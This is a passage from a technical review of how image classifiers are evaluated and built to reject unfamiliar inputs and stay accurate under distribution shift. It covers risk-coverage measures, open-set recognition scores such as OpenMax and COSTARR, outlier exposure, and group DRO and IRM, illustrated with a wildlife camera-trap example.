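| W R R R W | 0.497 | 1.36 | 0.24 |

Each step an error moves up the ranking raises the AURC by more than the step before. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the general rule that an error has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with lower scores. This weight is about 0.7 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the top 1%.

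Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight on confident errors excessive. They accept selective risk as a measure for a system with a fixed threshold, since a patient may want to know how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. But they object to averaging it over thresholds, because it counts only the inputs the system has accepted. They propose averaging the "generalised risk" instead, which is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. That average is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which appears in the last column and rises by the same 0.04 at each step. Normalising the AURC does not address their objection, since NAURC is only a rescaled AURC.

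In Traub and colleagues' comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the rankings on five. Three of the team, including Jaeger, had earlier recommended AURC. Their argument for AUGRC is strongest for general comparisons of methods. A team that will act only on its system's most confident answers has reason to give extra weight to errors among them, though the selective risk at its own threshold would be more informative than either AURC or AUGRC.

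### A better detector that is a worse selector

Liang and colleagues showed how far detection and selection measures can diverge. They tested EVA, a large pretrained image classifier with 88.76% accuracy on ImageNet, on a mix of ImageNet validation images and ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's list. They compared two scores on this classifier, ViM and the logit margin. ViM is a detection score based on how far an input's features depart from the main patterns in the training features, and the logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits.

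| Measure | ViM | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.944 | 0.765 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| False positive rate at 95% true positives (lower is better) | 0.279 | 0.816 |

ViM scored best on all three detection measures, but the margin did better on the risk-coverage curve. As Liang and colleagues tightened the threshold from accepting 95% of the ImageNet images to accepting 10%, the margin's selective risk fell and ViM's rose, which means that the predictions ViM discarded were right more often than the ones it kept.

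Both results can hold because they concern different comparisons. AUROC depends on whether ImageNet images score higher than new-class images, not on how right and wrong predictions are ordered among the ImageNet images. ViM separated those right and wrong predictions less well than the margin did. On ImageNet images alone, the average risk over the first 10% of coverage was 5.48% for ViM and 0.16% for the margin. Most of the errors were on ImageNet images, since EVA gets about 5,600 of the 50,000 validation images wrong and ImageNet-O has only 2,000 images. A perfect detector, accepting every ImageNet image and nothing else, would still have a selective risk of about 11%. Reducing the risk further requires rejecting the ImageNet images that EVA misclassifies.

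Liang and colleagues give two reasons why detection measures are misleading here. First, a detector rejects familiar images that the classifier got right, which the experiment supports. Second, pretrained classifiers "do not always make wrong predictions on label-shifted samples", so a system should not reject such images blindly. This contradicts their definition of label shift, under which the classifier always errs on such inputs. The remark could make sense for an image that also shows an object from the list, or for a new class that overlaps with an old one, but by the definition such an image would not be purely label-shifted. The demonstration does not need the second reason, because even if every prediction on ImageNet-O is wrong, ViM can do worse on selective risk because of how it ranks the familiar images.

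### One test for every confidence score

Jaeger and colleagues' earlier argument that researchers should judge failure-detection methods on the classifier's actual failures applies to four fields: misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation. They want researchers in all four to test their methods under a realistic range of shifts, with AURC as the main measure.

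Misclassification detection is often evaluated with a version of AUROC that measures how well a score separates a classifier's correct predictions from its errors. But some methods also change the classifier, and therefore which errors there are to detect. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. AURC counts those extra errors against the method.

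One of their results shows the difference. ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, had beaten Monte Carlo dropout on this version of AUROC. Monte Carlo dropout is a simpler technique that runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced ConfidNet's advantage in ranking errors, but also found that training with dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, dropout had a lower AURC than ConfidNet (0.067 against 0.073), so it was the better system overall.

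The full study covered six image datasets, including trail-camera photographs and tissue slides. It compared 13 confidence scores from all four fields on small convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. The tests included familiar images, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes both similar to and very different from the training classes. The study kept the architecture and training the same across scores wherever possible, so that differences between classifiers would not be mistaken for differences between scores.

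No published method beat the softmax baselines across this range. The convolutional network's AURC on familiar trail-camera photographs was 0.062 with the largest softmax probability and 0.143 with ConfidNet, compared with 0.070 and 0.144 on shifted ones. Detection scores performed best mainly on new classes very unlike the training data. The vision transformer had a lower AURC than the convolutional network on every dataset except the trail-camera one. Its scores ranked errors no better, so the lower AURC came from its higher accuracy.

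Jaeger and colleagues also found that standard 32-bit arithmetic had made the softmax baseline look worse than it was. It rounded the transformer's largest softmax probability to exactly 1 on 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, so those images could not be ranked against each other. Switching to 64-bit numbers cut the AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095 without changing any predictions. Earlier papers that reported beating softmax on such networks may have compared their methods with a needlessly weak baseline.

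Later work broadly supports the main finding. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked scores by AURC and AUGRC and found that simple probability-based scores dominated at detecting misclassifications. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform the simple baselines at this task.

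The case for a single standard holds only when the goal is to avoid wrong answers. AURC does not show how many photographs of a new species a system flagged. Jaeger and colleagues' new-class tests also leave out mistakes on familiar images, so their AURC figures for new classes understate the risk of a system that receives both kinds of image. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates misclassifications and outliers together, using versions of AURC and the F1 score for systems with two confidence scores. On a standard benchmark, these systems were substantially more reliable than those with one score.

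### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

Wang and colleagues approached the problem from the side of detection. They wanted a measure of the tension between classifying covariate-shifted inputs correctly and detecting that a shift has occurred. Their Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA) gives credit for two outcomes at a given threshold:

$$\mathrm{OAA} = \frac{p^{ci} + p^{co}}{|\mathcal{D}^{id}| + |\mathcal{D}^{ood}|}$$

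Here $p^{ci}$ is the number of accepted inputs classified correctly, whether shifted or not, and $p^{co}$ is the number of rejected OOD inputs that the classifier would have labelled wrongly. The denominator is the total number of test inputs. A correct answer on a photograph from a new site earns credit only if the system accepts it, so the measure does not favour accepting or rejecting all shifted inputs.

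The ideal selector for the weaker example classifier accepts exactly the 770 correct predictions. It rejects 60 photographs from the new site and 100 of the new species, and all 160 rejections count towards the OAA. It also rejects 70 familiar photographs that the classifier got wrong, but these do not count because they are not OOD. The OAA is (770 + 160)/1,000, or 0.93.

No selector can achieve a higher OAA with this classifier, because the 70 errors add nothing to the score whether the system accepts or rejects them. A second selector that accepted all 70 would also have an OAA of 0.93, but its selective risk would be 70/840, or 8.3%, instead of zero. OAA therefore suits the question that Wang and colleagues asked about shifted inputs, but it cannot show whether a selector rejects the classifier's errors on familiar inputs. A score of 1, which they describe as perfect detection and recognition,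 also requires a classifier that makes no such errors.

Mean OAA is the average of OAA over thresholds, and it can rank scores differently from AUROC. Wang and colleagues computed it for five scores on an ordinarily trained network. The largest softmax probability had the highest mean OAA, 0.661, but the lowest average AUROC of the five in their large-scale tests. The differences in mean OAA were small, with the other four scores between 0.641 and 0.658, and the mean depends on which thresholds are included.

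### How the test mix drives the result

Measures that pool several kinds of input also depend on how many of each the test contains. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of inputs of kind $k$, $a_k$ the share of that kind that the system accepts, and $w_k$ the share that it accepts and gets wrong. The selective risk of the pooled test is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_k \pi_k w_k}{\sum_k \pi_k a_k}$$

The first example system accepts 91.4% of familiar photographs, 65% of those from the new site and 30% of those showing the new species. With these rates and the corresponding error rates held fixed, only the mix changes in this table:

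| In-distribution / covariate-shifted / new-class | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 80.0% | 7.5% |
| 4.9% / 93.4% / 1.7% | 65.7% | 13.7% |
| 40% / 10% / 50% | 58.1% | 28.6% |

The second row uses the proportions of Liang and colleagues' combined ImageNet test, which contains 50,000 ordinary images, 17,256 new-class images and 19 corrupted copies of the ordinary set (950,000 images). The overall result therefore mostly reflects performance on corrupted images. The 19 copies correspond to the types of corruption in a standard collection, and nothing suggests that their number reflects how often corrupted images occur in use.

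The mix of inputs can also change which score performs better. In the test with only ordinary and new-class images, about 26% were new-class, and a score based on distance to the nearest training images had a better (lower) AURC than the logit margin, 0.108 against 0.117. In the combined test, where 1.7% were new-class, the margin had the better AURC, 0.054 against 0.072. *Know When to Abstain* found that the ranking also depends on which new classes are used. With EVA, the margin did better than a nearest-neighbour score when the new classes came from ImageNet-O, but worse when they came from three other collections.

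A small share of new-class images can raise the risk much more at low coverage than at full coverage. In the combined test, they add at most 1.7 percentage points to the risk at full coverage. But if a score ranked all 17,256 of them at the top, they alone would produce a risk of 17% at 10% coverage. This is one reason to look at the whole curve as well as its area.

AUROC and the open-set classification rate curve avoid this weakness because each of their rates has its own denominator. Doubling the number of new-species photographs leaves both measures unchanged on average, provided the added photographs are of the same sort. For the same reason, neither measure can give the share of accepted answers that will be wrong in use. If a developer reports acceptance and error rates separately for each kind of input, others can calculate that share for the mix they expect. For example, an ecologist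 whose new site supplies half of all photographs could put her own proportions into the formula.

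## Building a classifier that flags unknown classes

To test whether a system flags new species, its developers need photographs of species that the classifier has never seen but that an expert can name. They get these by leaving some labelled species out of training. Suppose the ecologists have labelled photographs of 20 species and divide them as follows:

| Role | Species | Use |
|---|---|---|
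| Known classes | 12 | Training the classifier, with separate photographs for validation and testing |
| Training outliers (optional) | 3 | Showing the network examples of what it should not recognise |
| Validation unknowns | 2 | Choosing the score and the threshold |
| Test unknowns | 3 | Measuring the finished system |

After training, the researchers compute a confidence score for each validation photograph and choose the threshold at which the system handles most of them correctly. They then run the system on the test species without further changes.

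*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) follows this procedure with ImageNet and reports operational open-set accuracy. This is the share of all test inputs that a system either labels correctly, if they are known, or rejects, if they are unknown, using a threshold fixed beforehand. Excluding the new site, the first example system correctly labels 628 familiar photographs and rejects 70 photographs of the new species, for a total of 698 out of 800, or about 87%, compared with 83% without a threshold.

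Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe a standard small benchmark in which researchers train a network on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes, test it on the other four and repeat this with five different divisions. In the paper's tests, performance depended much more on which classes were unknown than on how many there were. The ecologists should therefore try several divisions and hold out some species that closely resemble known ones.

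Anyone testing such a classifier also needs to check that the held-out classes are new. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that a widely used set of "unknown" ImageNet classes, from Vaze and colleagues, overlaps by more than 40% with the 1,000 known classes. On such a test, a system is penalised for recognising a familiar object. Pretraining causes a similar problem, because a network may have learned the unknown classes before its final training. To prevent this, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, trained every network from scratch.

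Before deployment, the ecologists will probably want to retrain the classifier with all 20 species as known classes. Retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer suit. To set a new one, they would need photographs of other species, perhaps from a neighbouring region, because none of the 20 would still be held out.

### Why softmax stays confident far from the training data

A classifier with a single feature $x$ and two classes shows how large open space risk, the share of the region assigned to known classes that lies far from any training example, can get. Let the logits be $x$ and $-x$, and let all the training examples lie between −3 and 3. The softmax probability of the first class is then

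$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

This score is 0.88 at $x = 1$ and differs from 1 by about two billionths at $x = 10$, where there are no training examples. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier accepts every input whose distance from zero exceeds 1.1. If $x$ can range from −100 to 100, the accepted region has a length of 197.8, of which 194 lies beyond the training examples, so the open space risk is 0.98. Rejecting everything outside the interval from −3 to 3 would reduce the risk to zero.

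Large networks behave in much the same way. Many of them are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. The argument rests on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $t$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

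$$z_i(tx) = t\, v_i \cdot x + a_i$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are fixed. The gaps between logits grow in proportion to $t$, so unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the largest softmax probability approaches 1.

However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that real images cannot produce arbitrarily high confidence, because pixel values have an upper limit. A photograph of a wolf is no further from the origin than one of a deer, so the theorem alone does not explain why a network might confidently label the wolf a deer. That mistake also depends on which features the network has learned.

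Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence away from the training data by training networks to give low confidence there, with little effect on ordinary test error. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

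### OpenMax

Scheirer and colleagues' definition does not specify how to measure distance or in which space. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, chose to measure it between patterns of activity inside the network rather than between pixels. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained classifier:

1. Run the training images through the network, keep those it classifies correctly, and record the activation vector of each. In the original version this is the list of logits.
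2. Average the vectors for each class.
3. For each class, measure how far its training images lie from that average and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted distribution converts a distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for the class.
4. For a new image, take the few highest-ranked classes and lower each one's logit according to its outlier probability.
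5. Add up the amounts removed to get a logit for an extra class, "unknown", and apply softmax to the whole list.
6. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose for simplicity that OpenMax adjusts only the top class. The animal classifier computes logits of 4 for deer, 2 for fox and 1 for badger, but this pattern is so unlike a typical deer's that the outlier probability is 75%. OpenMax therefore cuts the deer logit by 75%, to 1, and moves the 3 units removed to "unknown". The probabilities are now 0.61 for unknown, 0.22 for fox and 0.08 each for deer and badger, so the system rejects the photograph. If the outlier probability had been 10%, the system would have labelled the photograph "deer", with a probability of 0.76.

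OpenMax uses the whole list of logits because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales. An artificial image designed to score high as a hammerhead usually lacks this pattern, so its logits are far from the hammerhead average. Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, and in their ImageNet tests it did better than a threshold on softmax probabilities.

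They also identified OpenMax's main weakness, which is that an unfamiliar shark may produce a pattern too close to that of a known shark to be rejected. This is why the last step still includes a threshold for uncertainty. Van den Bergh and colleagues found results that fit this account when they tested a later version of OpenMax on three sets of ImageNet classes, with unknown classes increasingly similar to the known ones. Compared with the largest softmax probability, OpenMax raised the AUROC from 95.3% to 98.7% on the easiest set and from 80.1% to 83.4% on the middle one. On the hardest set, both scored 86.4%. An ecologist whose new species is another kind of deer may therefore gain little from using OpenMax instead.

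### The maximum logit and the closed-set baseline

A much simpler alternative is the maximum logit score, $s(x) = \max_i z_i$. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 14, 12 and 11 as for logits of 4, 2 and 1, but their maximum logits are 14 and 4. This difference can help flag new classes because a logit depends on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction. Wang and colleagues found that images from known classes had longer feature vectors than images from new ones in the datasets they examined. On small benchmarks, switching from softmax to the maximum logit raised their average AUROC from 91.6% to 92.5%.

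Vaze and colleagues used this score to challenge several years of reported progress. They trained a small network in three ways on the standard benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between its accuracy on the known classes and its AUROC for detecting new ones. Across many architectures trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 on both tests.

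They then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied image augmentation and other standard techniques. The improved classifier, using the maximum logit as its score, beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialised method the same improvements, there was almost no difference between the two. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods had come from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline.

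Vaze and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiment. With unlimited data, the usual training loss produces a calibrated classifier, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They reasoned that more accurate classifiers should be closer to this ideal, and that low confidence would then indicate a new class. But calibration only concerns inputs from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier of deer, foxes and badgers could still classify a wolf as one of them with any level of confidence.

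Later work found that higher accuracy doesn't always come with better detection. Wang and colleagues also found a positive relationship between the two on small datasets, but an inverse one on large datasets. In van den Bergh and colleagues' hardest test, a network trained with outlier exposure was less accurate than an ordinary one (84.6% against 85.7%) but had a higher AUROC with softmax (87.5% against 86.4%). Accuracy also can't help a developer choose between scores. In the middle test, changing the score on one ordinarily trained network raised the AUROC from 80.1% to 88.9% without changing its accuracy. The overlap between known and "unknown" classes also makes Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet correlations harder to interpret.

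The maximum logit has had mixed results since. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared it with the largest softmax probability on five pretrained networks and four collections of unknowns, and the softmax probability had the higher operational accuracy in 18 of the 20 comparisons. This is a reason to try both scores on the validation species.

### Training on outliers

The scores so far work with a classifier that has seen only known classes. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on an auxiliary set of outliers so that the network would learn to detect other, unseen ones. For a classifier with $K$ known classes, the loss is

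$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\right]$$

The first term falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The second is lowest when an outlier receives the same probability for every class. Its weight is $\lambda$, commonly 0.5 for images. If a training outlier gets logits of 4, 2 and 1, its average in the second term is 1.84. Equal probabilities of one third would reduce that to 1.10, so training moves the network's outputs for outliers towards equal probabilities.

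Hendrycks and colleagues reported significant improvements on language tasks and on small and large image tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the method more widely, on benchmarks from both OOD detection and open-set recognition. The table gives their AUROC results in percent, all with the maximum logit score. For the large benchmarks, they took outliers from either Places, a collection of scene photographs, or YFCC15M, a large general collection.

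| Test | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Small benchmarks, average | 92.5 | 96.6 |
| TinyImageNet, the hardest small benchmark | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| Large benchmarks, average | 82.7 | 78.9 (Places), 71.5 (YFCC15M) |
| New ImageNet classes, easy set | 80.3 | 82.4 (Places), 79.4 (YFCC15M) |
| New bird species, easy set | 88.3 | 79.2 (Places), 75.2 (YFCC15M) |

The individual YFCC15M results average about 74.0, not the reported 71.5, but both figures are well below the one for ordinary training. The large-benchmark average also includes two tests of covariate shift, in which the detector was supposed to flag altered images of known classes. Outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training on both, but it also did much worse on new bird species, so the covariate tests do not account for the whole decline.

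Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers. For the small benchmarks, they used 300,000 random images as training outliers, and these usually included the nearest neighbours of the test outliers. On the large benchmarks, this was not consistently true. Across datasets, detection got worse as the distance between training and test outliers grew. Results on the small benchmarks also got worse when they replaced the 300,000 images with YFCC15M. The detailed scores partly fit this explanation. Places slightly improved detection of new ImageNet classes but helped little in telling one bird species from another.

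Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that the data can't be the only cause. When they trained another classifier with the same outliers as an additional class, its performance did not decline in the same way. They attribute the difference to what they call magnitude collapse. Outlier exposure encourages short feature vectors for outliers, because short vectors make it easier to give every class the same probability. If some outliers closely resemble a known class, the network shortens that class's vectors too. An additional class avoids this pressure, since assigning outliers to it confidently requires long vectors.

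They demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits as known classes and the letters a to m as training outliers. The digit 1 looks much like an "i" or an "l". With outlier exposure, the system accepted and correctly labelled 66% to 87% of the 1s, depending on the score, compared with 94% to 98% with ordinary training. For most other digits, the rate with outlier exposure was at least 96.7%. With the additional class, the rate for the digit 1 also fell, to 67% with one of the scores.

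The next table compares the three kinds of training on the ImageNet tests. All three use the GHOST score, which divides the largest logit by a measure of how far the features deviate from those typical of the predicted class. Each cell gives the area under the open-set classification rate curve, then operational open-set accuracy, both in percent.

| Training | Easiest test | Middle test | Hardest test |
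|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 77.1 / 87.5 | 69.1 / 80.0 | 78.8 / 78.7 |
| Outliers in an additional class | 78.2 / 89.0 | 72.2 / 79.0 | 79.6 / 78.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 77.8 / 86.4 | 67.6 / 71.5 | 77.8 / 73.8 |

Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend the additional class, and the area under the curve supports this on all three tests. But at a fixed threshold, the additional class did slightly worse than ordinary training on the two harder tests. The choice of score also matters. With the largest softmax probability as the score, the additional class had an operational accuracy of only 65.2% on the middle test, against 76.4% for ordinary training. Ecologists who have photographs of animals outside their list have reason to try an additional class, but they should compare it with an ordinary classifier at the threshold they intend to use.

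### Whether a classifier learns the features it needs

Li and colleagues object to detecting new classes with a classifier trained only on known ones, because it may not learn the features that reveal a new class. In their test with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance failed to recognise dogs as new, with an AUROC of 0.537. The distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. It failed because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and no threshold can separate inputs with the same features.

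Li and colleagues then tested how much of the problem a better score could solve. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector could not be trained this way because it has no examples of the unknown classes in advance. Even this "oracle" made errors on the harder tests. With features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but the limit applies to linear separation, and a non-linear detector might do better with the same features.

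Another experiment examined information that was present in the features but hard to use. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknown classes often made detection worse on another, so a developer can't select them without knowing what the new classes will be.

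Adding outliers to the training data did not remove the difficulty either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers in an additional class. The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about outlier exposure. Van den Bergh and colleagues got better results with an additional class on ImageNet, but they chose the groups of classes by similarity.

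A network can learn the features needed to flag unknown classes from something other than the known classes. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) took three pretrained networks, left their features unchanged and trained only a final linear layer on six CIFAR-10 classes. They treated the other four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as unknown. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 48.1%, slightly worse than chance, with features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but 87.7% with features from CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text. All four scores they tried reached 84% to 88% with CLIP, compared with 48% to 65% with the ResNet.

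Li and colleagues partly accept this reply, since they agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. The experiment does not show which part of the pretraining made the difference, because the two networks differ in architecture, data and training objective. CLIP had also very probably seen frogs, horses, ships and trucks during pretraining, even though they were missing from the list of labels. The result may still be enough for an ecologist who wants to know when an animal is missing from her list, but it gives less assurance about a species that hardly appears in any collection of images.

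Li and colleagues' argument rules out a general guarantee, but it can't be used to predict how badly a given system will perform, which depends on the features and the new classes. The most direct way to find out is to test the system on held-out species similar to the new ones it is expected to encounter.

### Recent scores for trained classifiers

COSTARR, introduced by Rabinowitz and colleagues in 2025, is designed to recover information that the classifier computes but its last layer suppresses. That layer computes the logit for a class, such as deer, by multiplying each feature by a class-specific weight and adding up the products. Even a strong feature hardly affects the logit if its weight is tiny.

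Suppose one feature responds to a deer-like outline and another to stripes, with deer weights of 1.5 and 0.01. A typical deer has feature values of 2 and 0.2, and an unfamiliar striped animal has 2 and 5. Their deer logits are almost equal, at 3.002 and 3.05, although the animals look very different. COSTARR therefore keeps both the original features $F$ and their products with the weights, $H$. It joins them into one vector $C$, compares this with the average vector $\mu$ for the predicted class, and multiplies the result by the largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1 ($\lambda$):

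$$s(x) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C \cdot \mu}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert \mu\rVert}\right)$$

If the typical deer represents the class average, its similarity is 1 and the striped animal's is about 0.81. The striped animal therefore scores clearly lower, which would not happen using the logits alone.

Rabinowitz and colleagues set their thresholds on one collection of unknowns and then tested COSTARR on five pretrained networks. It had the highest operational accuracy in all 20 combinations of network and test collection, but the size of the improvement varied. On NINCO, a collection designed to avoid overlap with ImageNet, COSTARR reached 69.3% with a ResNet-50, compared with 67.5% for softmax and 62.3% for PostMax, a recent method that divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. With one of the newer networks, COSTARR reached 75.6% and PostMax 75.5%.

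COSTARR often gives a low score to an animal from a known class that the classifier has mislabelled, because COSTARR compares the animal with the average of the wrong class. Rabinowitz and colleagues consider this potentially useful, since rejecting the animal avoids a wrong label, but open-set recognition counts the rejection as an error.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from a trained classifier. The first summarises all the logits after subtracting their usual values. The second estimates the smallest change in the features that would alter the prediction, and the third measures how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. TriScore needs only in-distribution images for calibration and gives more weight to whichever signal is unusually high for the input.

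Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other scores on four ImageNet networks. On all four, it had the best average AUROC for detecting adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to mislead a classifier. These images usually still show a known class, so the result is little evidence of how well TriScore flags new species. They describe TriScore only as competitive on the standard OOD benchmarks, which do include new classes. The attacks also targeted the classifier rather than TriScore, and an attacker who knew about the detector might evade it more often.

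None of these comparisons establishes a single best method. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not include GHOST in their main comparison, and van den Bergh and colleagues did not test COSTARR. The two teams also used different networks and unknown classes. Since all these scores can run on the same trained classifier, the ecologists can compare them on their own validation species with little extra work before using the test species.

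## Building a classifier that stays accurate on shifted inputs

To find out whether a classifier copes with new sites, its developers hold out whole cameras, much as they hold out species when testing open-set recognition. Holding out random photographs isn't enough, because photographs from one camera share a background that the classifier may have learned. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the changes expected in use, such as different vegetation, light or camera angles.
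2. Collect labelled photographs from sites that differ in these ways, and record the site of each photograph. Each site is a separate domain.
3. Set aside some sites for validation and others for the final test.
4. Train the classifier on the remaining sites, with several different settings.
5. Choose the model that does best at the validation sites, without looking at the test sites.
6. Run that model on the test sites and report both average and worst-site accuracy.

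The first step matters because no training method handles every shift. Koh and colleagues built the WILDS datasets on the principle that "models cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts". They included training data from many domains so that a method could learn what varies between them.

The fifth step, choosing the settings, is easy to get wrong. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) notes that some earlier papers never explained how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data. A team with too few sites for a separate validation set can use leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. For each choice of settings, the team trains one model per training site, leaving that site out. It then picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the left-out sites and retrains on all the training sites. It is simpler to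 choose settings using spare photographs from the training sites, but this assumes that new sites will resemble old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on the test domain an "oracle" method and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

### Three training objectives

The ordinary method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the training examples and minimises their average loss:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

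Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average training loss, so a site with ten times as many photographs as another has ten times the influence. The trained model uses any pattern that lowers this average, including a background that happens to correlate with a species.

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest average loss in any group $g$:

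$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \hat{R}_g(f)$$

The groups can be sites, or combinations of a class and a suspected false cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the second kind in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

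| Training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| ERM, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| ERM, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, a large network can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the largest group loss, which group DRO minimises, can hardly fall further. On a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with these settings. Early stopping or a strong penalty prevents a perfect fit, and the two objectives then favour different networks. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on this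 task was 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ERM.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, looks for patterns that relate to the label in the same way in every training environment. It divides the classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features, and a final classifier $w$, and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

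The constraint requires one final classifier to be the best possible in each environment separately. If green grass indicates a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, no single classifier based on grass is optimal in both. This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

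Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its outputs. The penalty is zero if scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on an artificial problem in which they knew which cue was false. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and those from 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape predicted the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain.

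| Cue used | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Average in training | Worst in training | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 10% |

Combining the cues does not raise training accuracy above that of colour alone, because the combination gives the same answer as colour when the cues agree, and the classifier has to follow one of them when they disagree.

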